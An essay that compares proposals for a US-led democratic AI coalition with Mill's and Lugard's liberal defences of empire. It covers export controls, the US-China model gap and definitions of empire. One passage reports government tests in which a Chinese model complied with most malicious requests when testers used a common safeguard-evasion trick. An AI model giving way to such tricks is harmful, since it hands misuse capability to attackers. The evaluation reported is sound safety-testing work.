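# Proposals for a democratic AI coalition compared with the liberal argument for empire

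## Background: empire, alliance and leadership in AI

A democratic AI coalition is a proposed group of democracies, usually led by the United States, that would pool the resources for building advanced artificial intelligence, deny them to rivals and admit other states on conditions. Critics think the argument for it resembles the liberal argument for the British Empire, which John Stuart Mill made in the mid-nineteenth century and the colonial administrator Frederick Lugard made in the early twentieth. Judging that comparison requires knowing who controls the inputs to AI. It also requires a definition of empire, because people apply the word to almost any large power they dislike.

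### What a lead in AI could do

A country that gets a new technology first usually gains some money and military advantage before others copy it. People who expect more than this from AI have a particular kind of system in mind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" for AI that matches or exceeds leading human experts in most fields and can run in very many copies. Many writers prefer the older term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but usually means a system that does valuable work at or above human level, across a general range of tasks and with some autonomy. A government with either kind of system would have something like a large new population of researchers, programmers and analysts to put to work on whatever it liked.

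Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company with a commercial stake in the outcome, describes several ways that workforce could give a state power over others. The most concrete is cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in programs and chain them into attacks without human help. The partners used it for defence, and the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A hostile state with first access could have used the same ability to attack other countries' infrastructure. Another route is better weapons. Improvements in targeting or in the control of drone swarms could reach the field in weeks, since much of the change would be software.

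Research, especially research on AI, is the most important route to a lasting lead. If today's models help build their successors, the leading developer also advances faster than its rivals, and a small head start grows. If this process continues long enough, it might produce a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no other state or group of states could resist the leader.

That last step is disputed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear-armed states would still be able to destroy one another after the arrival of AGI. To disarm such a rival, an attacker would have to eliminate its weapons in a single strike, without ever having rehearsed the operation under real conditions. The defender can build decoys, move weapons at random and cut its command systems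 off from outside networks. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that even if Fearon is right, mistaken beliefs could lead to war, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack before it does.

Fearon's argument is persuasive, but it applies only to the nine countries that have nuclear weapons and to states with a reliable nuclear-armed ally. A lead in AI much too small to subdue China or Russia could still leave a middle-sized country in Africa or Southeast Asia with little ability to refuse the leader's terms. The comparison with empire concerns countries like these more than the great powers.

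### Compute and export controls

Compute means the advanced chips and data centres that developers need to train AI models and to run them each time somebody uses them. Talent and ideas matter too, but ideas spread easily. Chips are physical goods made in a small number of factories, so governments can stop them at a border. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the most significant factor within governments' control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025).

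The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design leading AI chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best ones. Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make memory, while Japanese firms supply equipment and materials. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and China cannot buy them. China has spent heavily on its own chip industry for years, but according to an analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei's output, measured by total processing performance, equals 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. China has the advantage in electricity. Chhabra estimates that it is adding seven or eight times as much energy supply as the United States.

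Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or related technology abroad. The first Trump administration restricted the sale of advanced lithography equipment to China. The Biden administration extended the controls to more equipment and, from October 2022, to advanced chips. The United States cannot run this system entirely alone, because the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and Japan controls its own. Together, however, a handful of allied governments can decide who gets the main input to AI.

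Chinese developers have ways around the controls. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from the summer of 2026, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl lists among them smuggled Nvidia chips and computing power rented in places like Malaysia. Chinese developers also practise distillation, in which they send an American model many queries and train their own model on the answers. Chhabra, a guest on the same programme, believes that without distillation the American lead would be about 18 months, at least double his estimate of the present one. Nobody can test that estimate, and Chhabra's employer sells the models in question. Better evidence that the controls have some effect comes from the heads of Chinese AI laboratories, who complain publicly that they cannot get enough compute.

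The US and Chinese governments both treat leadership in AI as a contest. In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow down and asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them. China's commerce ministry objected, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

### How far apart the two countries are

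The newest estimate, from late November 2026, is a projection in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. It puts the gap at up to nine months and links it to export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. Measurements from earlier in the year suggest a similar range, though they vary by test.

The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has published the most explicit method for comparing models. CAISI (2026) assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and estimates both from the scores of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model the centre had tested by that spring, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older.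 DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had put V4 level with American models only two months old. The centre's figure deserves more trust because the centre committed to a list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which for a few days seemed to have closed the gap with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a comparison of front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website that users see. The British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. On the podcast, after K3's release, Chhabra still put the American lead at six to nine months,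 and OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, put it at about six.

There are signs, though, that the gap is narrowing. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute placed two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Leading open models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed by six to ten months on these tasks through most of 2025. The gap looks steadier over a longer period. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by between four and 14 months, and by seven on average, according to the research group Epoch AI.

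Some accounts give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 per cent. This can be consistent with a lag of many months, because a test shows almost no difference between two models that can both do nearly everything on it. In the American government's tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, the scores were 44 and 78.

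A reasonable working estimate of the lead in public models is six to nine months. That matters a good deal in cyber-attack and defence, but it is far from decisive unless the lead starts to compound.

### Empire, informal empire, hegemony and alliance

Many scholars now start from the political scientist Michael Doyle's definition of empire. In *Empires* (1986), Doyle describes empire as a relationship in which one state controls the effective political sovereignty of another political society. The control may be formal or informal, and a state may acquire it by force, through the collaboration of local elites or through economic dependence. The word "effective" makes the test who actually decides, regardless of treaties or official borders. Motive is not part of the definition, so whether a state is well-meaning or selfish does not determine whether it is an empire or an ally.

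In a formal empire, the ruling state annexes territory or governs it through its own officials. From 1858, the British Crown governed British India through a viceroy who answered to London, so Indians lost the final say over taxes, courts and schools as well as war and trade.

Informal empire is control over another state's important decisions without annexation or direct administration. After British troops occupied Egypt in 1882, the country kept its own ruler and ministers, but the ministers had to follow British "advice" on important questions or give up their posts. Informal empire is the hardest of the four relationships to identify from outside, because the weaker state's officials still formally make its decisions even though they have lost the power to decide otherwise.

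Under hegemony, the leading state directs the external conduct of other states, which keep control of their internal affairs. Sparta stood in roughly this position in the Peloponnesian League of the fifth century BC. Its allies followed it to war, but they paid it no regular tribute and mostly governed their own cities, though Sparta preferred them to be oligarchies. An alliance is a looser arrangement, an agreement between states that keep their sovereignty and give up only what they promise. In their treaty of 1902, Britain and Japan each promised to stay neutral if the other fought one power in East Asia, and to join the war if a second power entered against its ally. Japan was the weaker partner, but it gave up no more than Britain did. Each lost some freedom to choose between war and peace, in circumstances that the treaty named and for a term of five years.

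These relationships differ in which decisions the weaker party can no longer make for itself. An ally has bound itself on a few stated matters. A state under a hegemon has lost control of much of its foreign policy, and a society under an empire has also lost control of its domestic policy, whether or not a foreign governor lives in the capital. A relationship can change from one kind to another over time. Athens began as the leader of a voluntary league against Persia, but within a few decades it was placing garrisons in its allies' cities and moving their serious trials to its own courts. Athens never announced this change in a treaty, but allies that had joined freely could no longer leave.

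### The liberal defence of empire

Many nineteenth-century defenders of empire appealed to a civilizing mission rather than to profit or glory. This was the claim that a more advanced society may or must govern a less advanced one in order to improve it. Liberal imperialism is the broader term for defending rule over other peoples on liberal grounds such as progress, law and liberty. Its supporters often wanted representative government at home while denying it, for the time being, to the peoples under their rule.

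The proposals for a democratic AI coalition do not call for annexation or colonial rule, so any resemblance to the liberal argument for empire must lie in the reasoning. Liberal defenders of empire argued that their society's better institutions entitled it to make decisions for other peoples, that those peoples would benefit, that a worse power would step in if it held back, and that everyone would eventually be glad of the result. Do the coalition proposals rely on the same reasoning? If so, is that a reason to reject them, or does it only show which of their premises need the closest checking, given how the same premises turned out under empire?

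## The case for a democratic lead in AI

Two people wrote most of the case for a democratic AI coalition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays in June 2024. Dario Amodei has written half a dozen since, and his company has published a policy paper. Both think that whoever leads in advanced AI will have great power over everyone else, so democracies should lead. They agree much less about what democracies should do with that lead, and Amodei's answer changed between 2024 and 2026.

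### Military superiority and permanent dictatorship

Aschenbrenner starts from superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human experts. A country that had it could put the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers to work on weapons, and he expects them to make a century of military progress in under ten years. His main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, which he counts as a lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks. Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and at least 20,000 people. Aschenbrenner reasons that if AI squeezes decades of research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the American lead over Iraq.

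Aschenbrenner thinks this would hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build interceptors faster than a rival could build missiles. This is the weakest step in his argument. James Fearon's objection to disarming strikes applies to it, and Aschenbrenner does not show that a defender would fail to adapt. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the Gulf War is much better evidence of what a country with a technological lead could do to a non-nuclear state than to a nuclear one.

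Aschenbrenner is equally worried about what a dictator could do at home. Every dictator so far has needed soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order or join a coup. Robots programmed to obey one person would remove that check, and AI could assess every citizen for signs of dissent. A dictatorship with these tools might never end. He says he wants democracy to prevail because it lets people experiment, disagree and correct mistakes, not because he has better values than the Chinese government. He says he does not know what the right values are.

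Aschenbrenner also argues for a lead on safety grounds. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system much smarter than its developers will do what they intend, a problem researchers call alignment. A developer could stop for six months to work on it if it were two years ahead, but probably would not stop at all with a lead of only two months. Aschenbrenner sees the lead partly as time a government can use, and he doubts that a treaty could provide the same time.

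Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clearly going to win the race to superintelligence. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expects China to agree because it would know that it had lost. But the United States could break its promise with few consequences, so China would have good reason to doubt it. Aschenbrenner also warns that a country about to fall behind for good has a strong incentive to attack its rival's data centres while it still can. The offer would have to arrive late enough for China to see that it cannot win and early enough to prevent such an attack, and it isn't obvious that such a moment exists.

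His view of how China might catch up differed from much of what Amodei's company says now. He expected China to make enough chips on an older manufacturing process, build power stations much faster than the United States could, and steal the rest of what it needed. His most urgent recommendation was therefore to protect American laboratories from spies. Huawei's small output compared with Nvidia's suggests that he underestimated the chip shortage. He was more accurate about copying, given how much distillation has helped Chinese developers.

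### The entente strategy

Amodei put the coalition at the centre of his plan. In "Machines of Loving Grace", published in October 2024, he was hopeful about what AI would do for medicine and poverty but saw no reason to expect it to favour democracy. Autocrats use surveillance and propaganda, and AI improves both. He argued that people who wanted AI to help democracy would have to work to make that happen.

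Amodei called his proposal the entente strategy. A group of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries until they had a clear lead, even if only a temporary one. They would use that lead to gain military superiority (the stick), while offering a share in the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) to more and more countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grew, its remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

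If it all worked, the result might be what Amodei called an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, and for a while the democracies had no serious rival. He hoped AI could make this position last. He also hoped for change inside autocracies, because democracies with better AI could supply people there with information and AI services that their governments would be unable to block. He expected this to tilt countries gradually towards democracy, without the need for propaganda.

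The entente strategy is gentler in tone than Aschenbrenner's plan but goes further politically. His deal would leave the Chinese government in place and out of America's reach. The entente strategy gives the coalition the job of spreading democracy and offers the benefits only to those who support that work. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks the strategy is against America's own interests, reported that some of its supporters privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

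People much closer to government were by then proposing similar ideas. In December 2024 Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, urged the United States to work with allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was a co-author. In July 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended using technology partnerships to draw "swing states" closer to the United States. It also recommended offering them useful AI applications, partly so that they would feel less need for frontier computing power of their own. CNAS was more candid than Amodei about such incentives, because it explained how the country offering them would benefit.

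Amodei repeatedly argued for export controls. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models at the start of 2025, some commentators concluded that the controls had failed. He wrote that they had become "even more existentially important", a line ChinaTalk quoted when interviewing him. He reasoned that one Chinese company could now build models at or near the frontier, as three to five American companies already could, and that a rival this close would gain more from each extra chip.

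### Limits on democracies and AI companies

*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, includes democracies among those who might use powerful AI to seize power. He ranks them all by their access to AI, the political power they start with and their record of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, since China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second. Their safeguards against a government that turns on its own people depend partly on the government needing many people to carry out its orders, and with AI it would need very few. Undemocratic countries with large data centres come third, since their governments might seize them. AI companies come last, but they could still use their products to manipulate enormous numbers of users. Amodei admits that this is awkward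 for the head of an AI company to say.

The essay also answers people who think the danger is smaller than he claims. He is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror, because AI might find submarines or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. Countries could defend themselves with their own drones and cyberdefences only if their AI were about as good as the attacker's, and the leader's advantage may compound. Even a stable balance of power would not satisfy him, because it could leave the world divided into blocs where only the government has powerful AI.

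Amodei therefore wants democracies to be strong enough to defend themselves and contain autocracies, and he would begin by banning the sale of chips, chip-making tools and data centres to China. He believes China is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, and that the critical period for building powerful AI falls within those years. If he is right, the ban has to hold for only a few years, but if powerful AI arrives later than he expects, the ban gives China a long time and a strong motive to build its own supply chain.

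He thinks democracies should use AI in national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. The American government could perhaps record every conversation in public places without breaking the constitution. Nobody could have sorted through the recordings before, but AI could use them to map citizens' loyalties, so he supports new laws and possibly a constitutional amendment. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, with safeguards, because democracies may need both. His main fear about the weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

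These limits are a serious answer to the complaint that advocates of a democratic lead trust democracies too much, but they mostly protect a democracy's own citizens. The surveillance ban covers only domestic surveillance, and the same essay supports using democratic intelligence services against autocracies. Foreigners would depend on a proposed international taboo, under which some large-scale surveillance, some propaganda and certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons might count as crimes against humanity. An American could take a complaint about the domestic rules to court, while a Kenyan or an Indonesian would be relying on a norm that does not exist yet.

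### How a lead could reinforce itself

In May 2026 Anthropic said it wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI by 2028. Its policy paper describes two scenarios for that year. In the better one, the US government has closed the loopholes in its export controls. One loophole is that the law covers the sale of American chips but not remote access to them in foreign data centres. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not. In the worse scenario, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres serve much of the poorer world with models that are cheap and good enough. That gap is not much smaller than the present one, so Anthropic evidently does not regard today's lead as safe.

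The company expects a large lead to grow by itself, for a technical reason and a political one. The technical reason is that more compute lets researchers run more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and better models help build their successors. In September Amodei wrote that this process had begun across the industry and had sped up progress drastically since the summer. The political reason is that a commanding lead would make the United States and its allies more attractive partners. More countries would buy American AI and join the group that sets international norms, the best scientists would keep moving to the countries at the frontier, and Washington would gain leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

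I find the technical half of this much more convincing than the political half.

In the paper's own worse scenario, countries choose Chinese systems because they cost less and can run on the buyer's premises, even though American ones are better. Governments have also long tended to avoid depending on a single supplier, and a bigger lead gives them more reason to do so.

Anthropic makes a safety argument similar to Aschenbrenner's, that a close race pushes companies to release models too early and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites American government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, against 8 per cent for American models. These figures are good evidence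 that Chinese developers did less to prevent misuse. But American companies are also racing one another, so it is still unclear whether they would slow down if China were further behind.

The paper distinguishes the Chinese Communist Party from the Chinese people, for whom it expresses respect, and supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. It predicts that those talks will go best when the United States is far ahead.

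### Who could join, and on what terms

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives the fullest description of the coalition. In it, Amodei develops the entente strategy into something closer to the outline of a treaty. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, and concludes that AI should shape all future strategy between states. He argues that democracies should form a global coalition and keep increasing the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out.

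Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would use AI to defend one another, including against AI threats, by together producing enough drones and cyberdefences and by sharing intelligence. They would agree on compatible safety rules, so that a company could satisfy several regulators with one set of tests, and might approve new medicines jointly. Amodei also wants them to cooperate if AI causes mass unemployment, because an economic crisis in one country can spread to others.

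The main condition of entry is that members reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. Courts or senior officials must be able to stop autonomous weapons, and governments may not use such weapons at home. Governments must also stop buying citizens' data in bulk from private companies to get around privacy law. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the state should have AI at least as capable as the state's. Read literally, these terms would have kept out the United States, since Amodei says American law still allowed the bulk purchases. He does not say who would decide whether a candidate had met the standard or what would happen to a member that stopped meeting it, the two things a small country would most want to know before joining.

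Much of the plan has changed since October 2024. Under the entente strategy, countries earned the benefits by supporting efforts to promote democracy. Under the June essay's plan, they would have to meet standards for their own use of AI, and countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join if they did. A monarchy that accepted the safeguards could apparently join without holding an election. The pressure to join now comes from the disadvantages of being excluded rather than from the coalition's military superiority, although the coalition would still be heavily armed. Amodei now promises that each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and hopes that the whole world will eventually join. If it does not, the coalition would be well placed to contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression.

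The new version requires less of other countries, which makes it easier to defend. Its promise of sovereignty is harder to assess, because a state can keep full legal authority while using it brings growing disadvantages, and Amodei wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. The US government has its own coalition on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, and was already pressing its partners in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* that a leaked State Department letter that month warned 35 countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives.

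### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown came only three months after the coalition essay, but keeps most of the coalition plan. It proposes three steps. First, companies admit independent evaluators who work inside them, almost like employees. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei says the United States need not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

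In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restated the last step as American coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei rejects a pause in development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He praises the White House for agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The proposed timing of talks with China changed. Aschenbrenner would have offered China a deal after winning, and in its May paper Anthropic expected talks to go best from a position of great strength. In January, Amodei said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception. By the autumn he wanted the United States to try coordinating with China while the lead was still modest.

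Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But American companies lead by only six to nine months, so if they alone delayed those capabilities by a year, Chinese companies that kept their present pace would get there first. The plan therefore needs a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown. Amodei keeps the export controls because they might lengthen the lead, while coordination might bring about a slowdown. Each approach makes the other harder. A government that cannot buy chips has less reason to trust the country withholding them, and may suspect that a call for both sides to slow down is another way of keeping it behind.

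Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead must be in, how large it must be, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. The criticism is fair, because the most vivid comparisons in Amodei's essays concern gaps of several years, and he says little about what a state could do to its rivals with a six-month lead.

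### Four claims that need separate defences

The advocates make four claims: democracies should deny rivals the means to build advanced AI, stay ahead in AI themselves, set rules for other countries, and help change how other countries are governed. Readers, and sometimes the advocates themselves, confuse these claims, but a person can accept any of them and reject the next.

All the advocates support denial, although Aschenbrenner puts more weight on stopping theft than on stopping sales. It is also the easiest claim to defend, since no government owes a military rival the parts for a weapon. But it is unclear whom the policy would cover. Amodei's June essay proposes denying the supply chain to "those outside" the coalition in one sentence and to "adversaries" in another. Both terms include China, but under the first, a neutral country that wants to trade with both sides would also lose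 access to the most important input to AI because it declined to join.

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic all want democracies to stay ahead, but they disagree about how long the lead should last. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years, to be used first for safety and then for a settlement. In 2024, Amodei would have accepted a temporary lead in the hope of making it durable. Anthropic now says the contest has no finish line. A lead for a few dangerous years is much easier to justify than one with no planned end, because almost any state will tolerate more in an emergency than it would accept permanently.

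The proposals differ more on setting rules for other countries. Aschenbrenner is the most direct, arguing that the United States should use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear weapons. Anthropic says that the political systems that build the best AI will shape the rules, and that elected governments should have that responsibility. In June, Amodei confined his detailed standards to countries that choose to join. The danger from Beijing cannot justify rules for everyone, because most of the countries that would have to follow them threaten nobody with AI. The better argument for such rules is that some harms cross borders. A model built in any country might help a terrorist make a biological weapon that kills people around the world. This argument supports narrow rules about dangerous capabilities, but gives much weaker support to rules about whose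 chips a country buys or whose data centres it hosts.

Only Amodei clearly supports changing other governments, and his firmness has varied. In 2024 the coalition was meant to promote democracy. In January 2026 he wanted democratic intelligence services to be able to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raised the possibility that people cannot accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists, a stronger version of his position that he did not quite adopt. The reasoning follows from his fear of a world divided into blocs. If AI can make repression permanent, keeping an autocracy from conquering its neighbours does not help the people who live under it. By June he was asking only that members give up AI-powered repression, while the coalition worked to contain the regimes that refused. Anthropic's paper proposes making repression harder and gaining leverage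 over Beijing, but it does not call for a different Chinese government, and Aschenbrenner would promise to leave the current one alone.

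## The liberal case for empire, as its defenders made it

John Stuart Mill could hardly ignore the contradiction between liberty at home and British rule in India. From 1823 to 1858 he worked in London for the East India Company, a trading company that had conquered much of India and governed it on Britain's behalf. In *On Liberty* (1859) he explained when a government may coerce people for their own good, and in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he explained how a free country should govern its dependencies.

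Frederick Lugard was a soldier and official who made the 1890 treaty that brought Uganda under British control, and later governed Nigeria. His book *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922) became a handbook for British administrators across the region, according to Ezekwem's review.

Mill and Lugard disagreed about a good deal, but together they supply an argument with five premises:

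1. Some societies have better institutions than others. Mill divides Britain's larger dependencies into those ready for representative government, such as Canada and Australia, and those still far from it, such as India.
2. Rule or guidance by the society with better institutions benefits the people under it. Mill considers such rule legitimate if it does the most to help them reach "a higher stage of improvement".
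3. Those people cannot yet secure the same benefits for themselves. Mill allows despotism only over societies that cannot yet improve through free discussion.
4. If the better-governed society holds back, a worse power or disorder will prevail. Lugard tells his readers that Germany coveted Africans' lands and that only membership of the British Empire saved them.
5. The arrangement serves the whole world, and in time it will end or others will share in it. Lugard calls the tropics "the heritage of mankind", and Mill says compulsion must stop once a people can improve by persuasion.

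The conclusion is that the better-governed society may rule the other without its consent.

### Mill's exception to liberty

*On Liberty* is best known for arguing that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. Mill makes an exception for children, who need protection from their own mistakes, and then extends it to whole societies that he regards as still in their childhood. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", Mill writes, provided that the ruler aims at their improvement and actually achieves it. He argues that liberty improves people through free and equal discussion, and he thinks some peoples cannot yet learn that way. Once they can, in his view, nobody may coerce them for their own good.

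This exception does not favour foreign rulers, and one of Mill's two examples of a good despot is Akbar, who ruled the Mughal Empire from India in the sixteenth century. Mill added an argument for foreign rule two years later. He thought that some societies had no internal source of improvement and so depended on a good despot to improve. He argued that a good one was a rare accident among their own despots, and the next might be terrible, whereas a more civilised nation ought to be able to supply a succession of good rulers, protect them with irresistible force and give them the benefit of its own experience. He did not expect any nation to meet this ideal, but he thought that rulers who came nowhere near it betrayed the highest moral trust a nation can hold, and he called those who did not even try "selfish usurpers".

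The claim that Indians could not improve through discussion is the least supported part of the case. In 1823, the year Mill joined the Company, the Bengali reformer Rammohun Roy petitioned a British government against new censorship of the Indian press, using free discussion to ask for more of it. Jeremy Bentham, who founded Mill's utilitarian school, also disagreed with Mill. He thought that colonial subjects were the best judges of their own interests and that forcing improvement on them was unjust and futile, as Forman-Barzilai (2007) explains in a review of *A Turn to Empire*.

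Japan later showed that a non-European society could acquire much of what liberals admired in Europe without Europeans governing it. After 1868 its own leaders built railways, a conscript army and a national school system, and in 1890 they opened a parliament. But Japan began with a literate elite and a fairly unified country, so not every society could necessarily have done the same.

### Governing from a distance

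Mill is also one of the best critics of his second premise. A government that answers to its own people has a reason to treat them well, but the British rulers of India answered to voters in Britain. Mill calls this despotism too. Foreign officials learn slowly what a local person of average ability knows by instinct. They depend on local informants without knowing whom to trust, and they tend to trust whoever is most submissive.

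British voters could not correct these mistakes, because they knew almost nothing about India and usually interfered in the wrong place. Mill's example is the popular demand that government schools in India offer Bible lessons. The campaigners meant to be fair, and the lessons would have been optional, but Indian parents would still have assumed that a government paying for Christian teaching meant to convert their children.

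Mill thought settlers were a bigger problem. Many of them treated Indians as "mere dirt under their feet", and British politicians heard the settlers' complaints first because they had friends and newspapers at home. Even when the British public wanted to help the oppressed, it tended to hear from deposed princes and rich landholders, since the poor could not reach it. Mill concluded that the best security for good government is to make rulers answer to the people they govern, and that making them answer to anybody else is as likely to do harm as good.

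John Stuart Mill wanted a permanent body of trained officials to govern India, with the British government keeping only a right to inspect their work and veto their decisions. The East India Company had been such a body, and he feared that its abolition in 1858 would badly harm both countries. He admitted that this arrangement was far from ideal and called the whole problem "a choice of imperfections".

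Trained officials would know more about India than a cabinet minister who held the post briefly, but Indians still could not dismiss them. By Mill's own principle, India lacked the best security for good government, and the quality of its government depended on the character of the men in charge. He wrote that Company rule had brought constant improvement, but he gave no figures, and he was praising his former employer only four years after a major rebellion across northern India.

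Mill also did not say who should decide when Indians were ready to govern themselves. In practice the British would decide, including officials whose careers would end with Indian self-government.

### Rivals and disorder

Mill cites the danger of a worse power taking over only when discussing the settler colonies. He says their loose connection with Britain prevents a more despotic or aggressive state from absorbing them and using their strength, but that Britain ought to let them go if they deliberately choose to leave. He therefore treats this danger as a reason for a voluntary association and does not use it to justify despotism in India.

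Lugard applies the same reasoning to people who had no such choice. Africans owed their escape from Germany to the empire, he argues, so it might be fair to ask them to help pay for the war and for future defence. He suggests consulting "the vocal minority and the more intelligent chiefs", and has no doubt that the African would agree "if he understood". Britain had decided that Africans needed protection, chosen itself as their protector and was now considering how much they should pay. Governments also used the threat from rivals to justify taking colonies.

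Lugard's evidence about disorder is stronger. When he reached Uganda in 1890, Protestants, Catholics and Muslims were fighting a three-sided civil war. In northern Nigeria in 1902, he says, armies of 10,000 to 15,000 men were raiding for slaves and had emptied hundreds of square miles of good land. Twenty years later the raids had stopped, and the local courts had freed more than 50,000 slaves. Even if he exaggerated, ending the raids greatly benefited the people who would have been captured.

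Uganda is a weaker example, because outsiders had helped cause the disorder. Lugard himself describes the three sides as British, French and Arab factions, and in 1892 his own troops helped the Protestants defeat the Catholics. His comparison of conditions before and after British rule also leaves out other remedies. A treaty against slave-raiding, enforced by outside powers, might have achieved some of the same results without giving Britain control of taxes, land and law.

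### The tropics as a common inheritance

Mill justified British rule in India mainly by its benefit to Indians. Lugard, by contrast, said openly that Europeans would never develop Africa out of "pure philanthropy". The "dual mandate" of his title is a duty to benefit both Africans and Europe's industrial workers. Britain's population had roughly doubled between 1816 and 1891, and its factories needed tropical raw materials. Lugard thought Africa had plenty to spare, and said that millions of tons of oil-nuts had been rotting in the forests because Africans did not know their value.

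Lugard concludes from this that nobody has an exclusive claim to the tropics. In his view, a colonial power has no right to keep their products for itself, and the inhabitants have no right to withhold them from people who need them. Britain therefore had to keep its colonies open to merchants of every nation, a policy known as the open door. Lugard contrasts this with French policy, which reserved colonial products and markets for France as far as possible. He borrows a phrase from Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary of the 1890s, who had called the British "trustees of civilisation for the commerce of the world".

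The open door did limit British self-interest, and Lugard accepted that a British monopoly would break the trust unless the colony consented or benefited. But West Africans had sold palm oil to British merchants for most of the nineteenth century, long before Britain governed the interior, so they knew it had value. Even if outsiders have a right to buy a product, that does not give them a right to govern the people who produce it. Lugard also does not apply the principle to Britain, since Nigerians had no say over Welsh coal even though the world needed that too.

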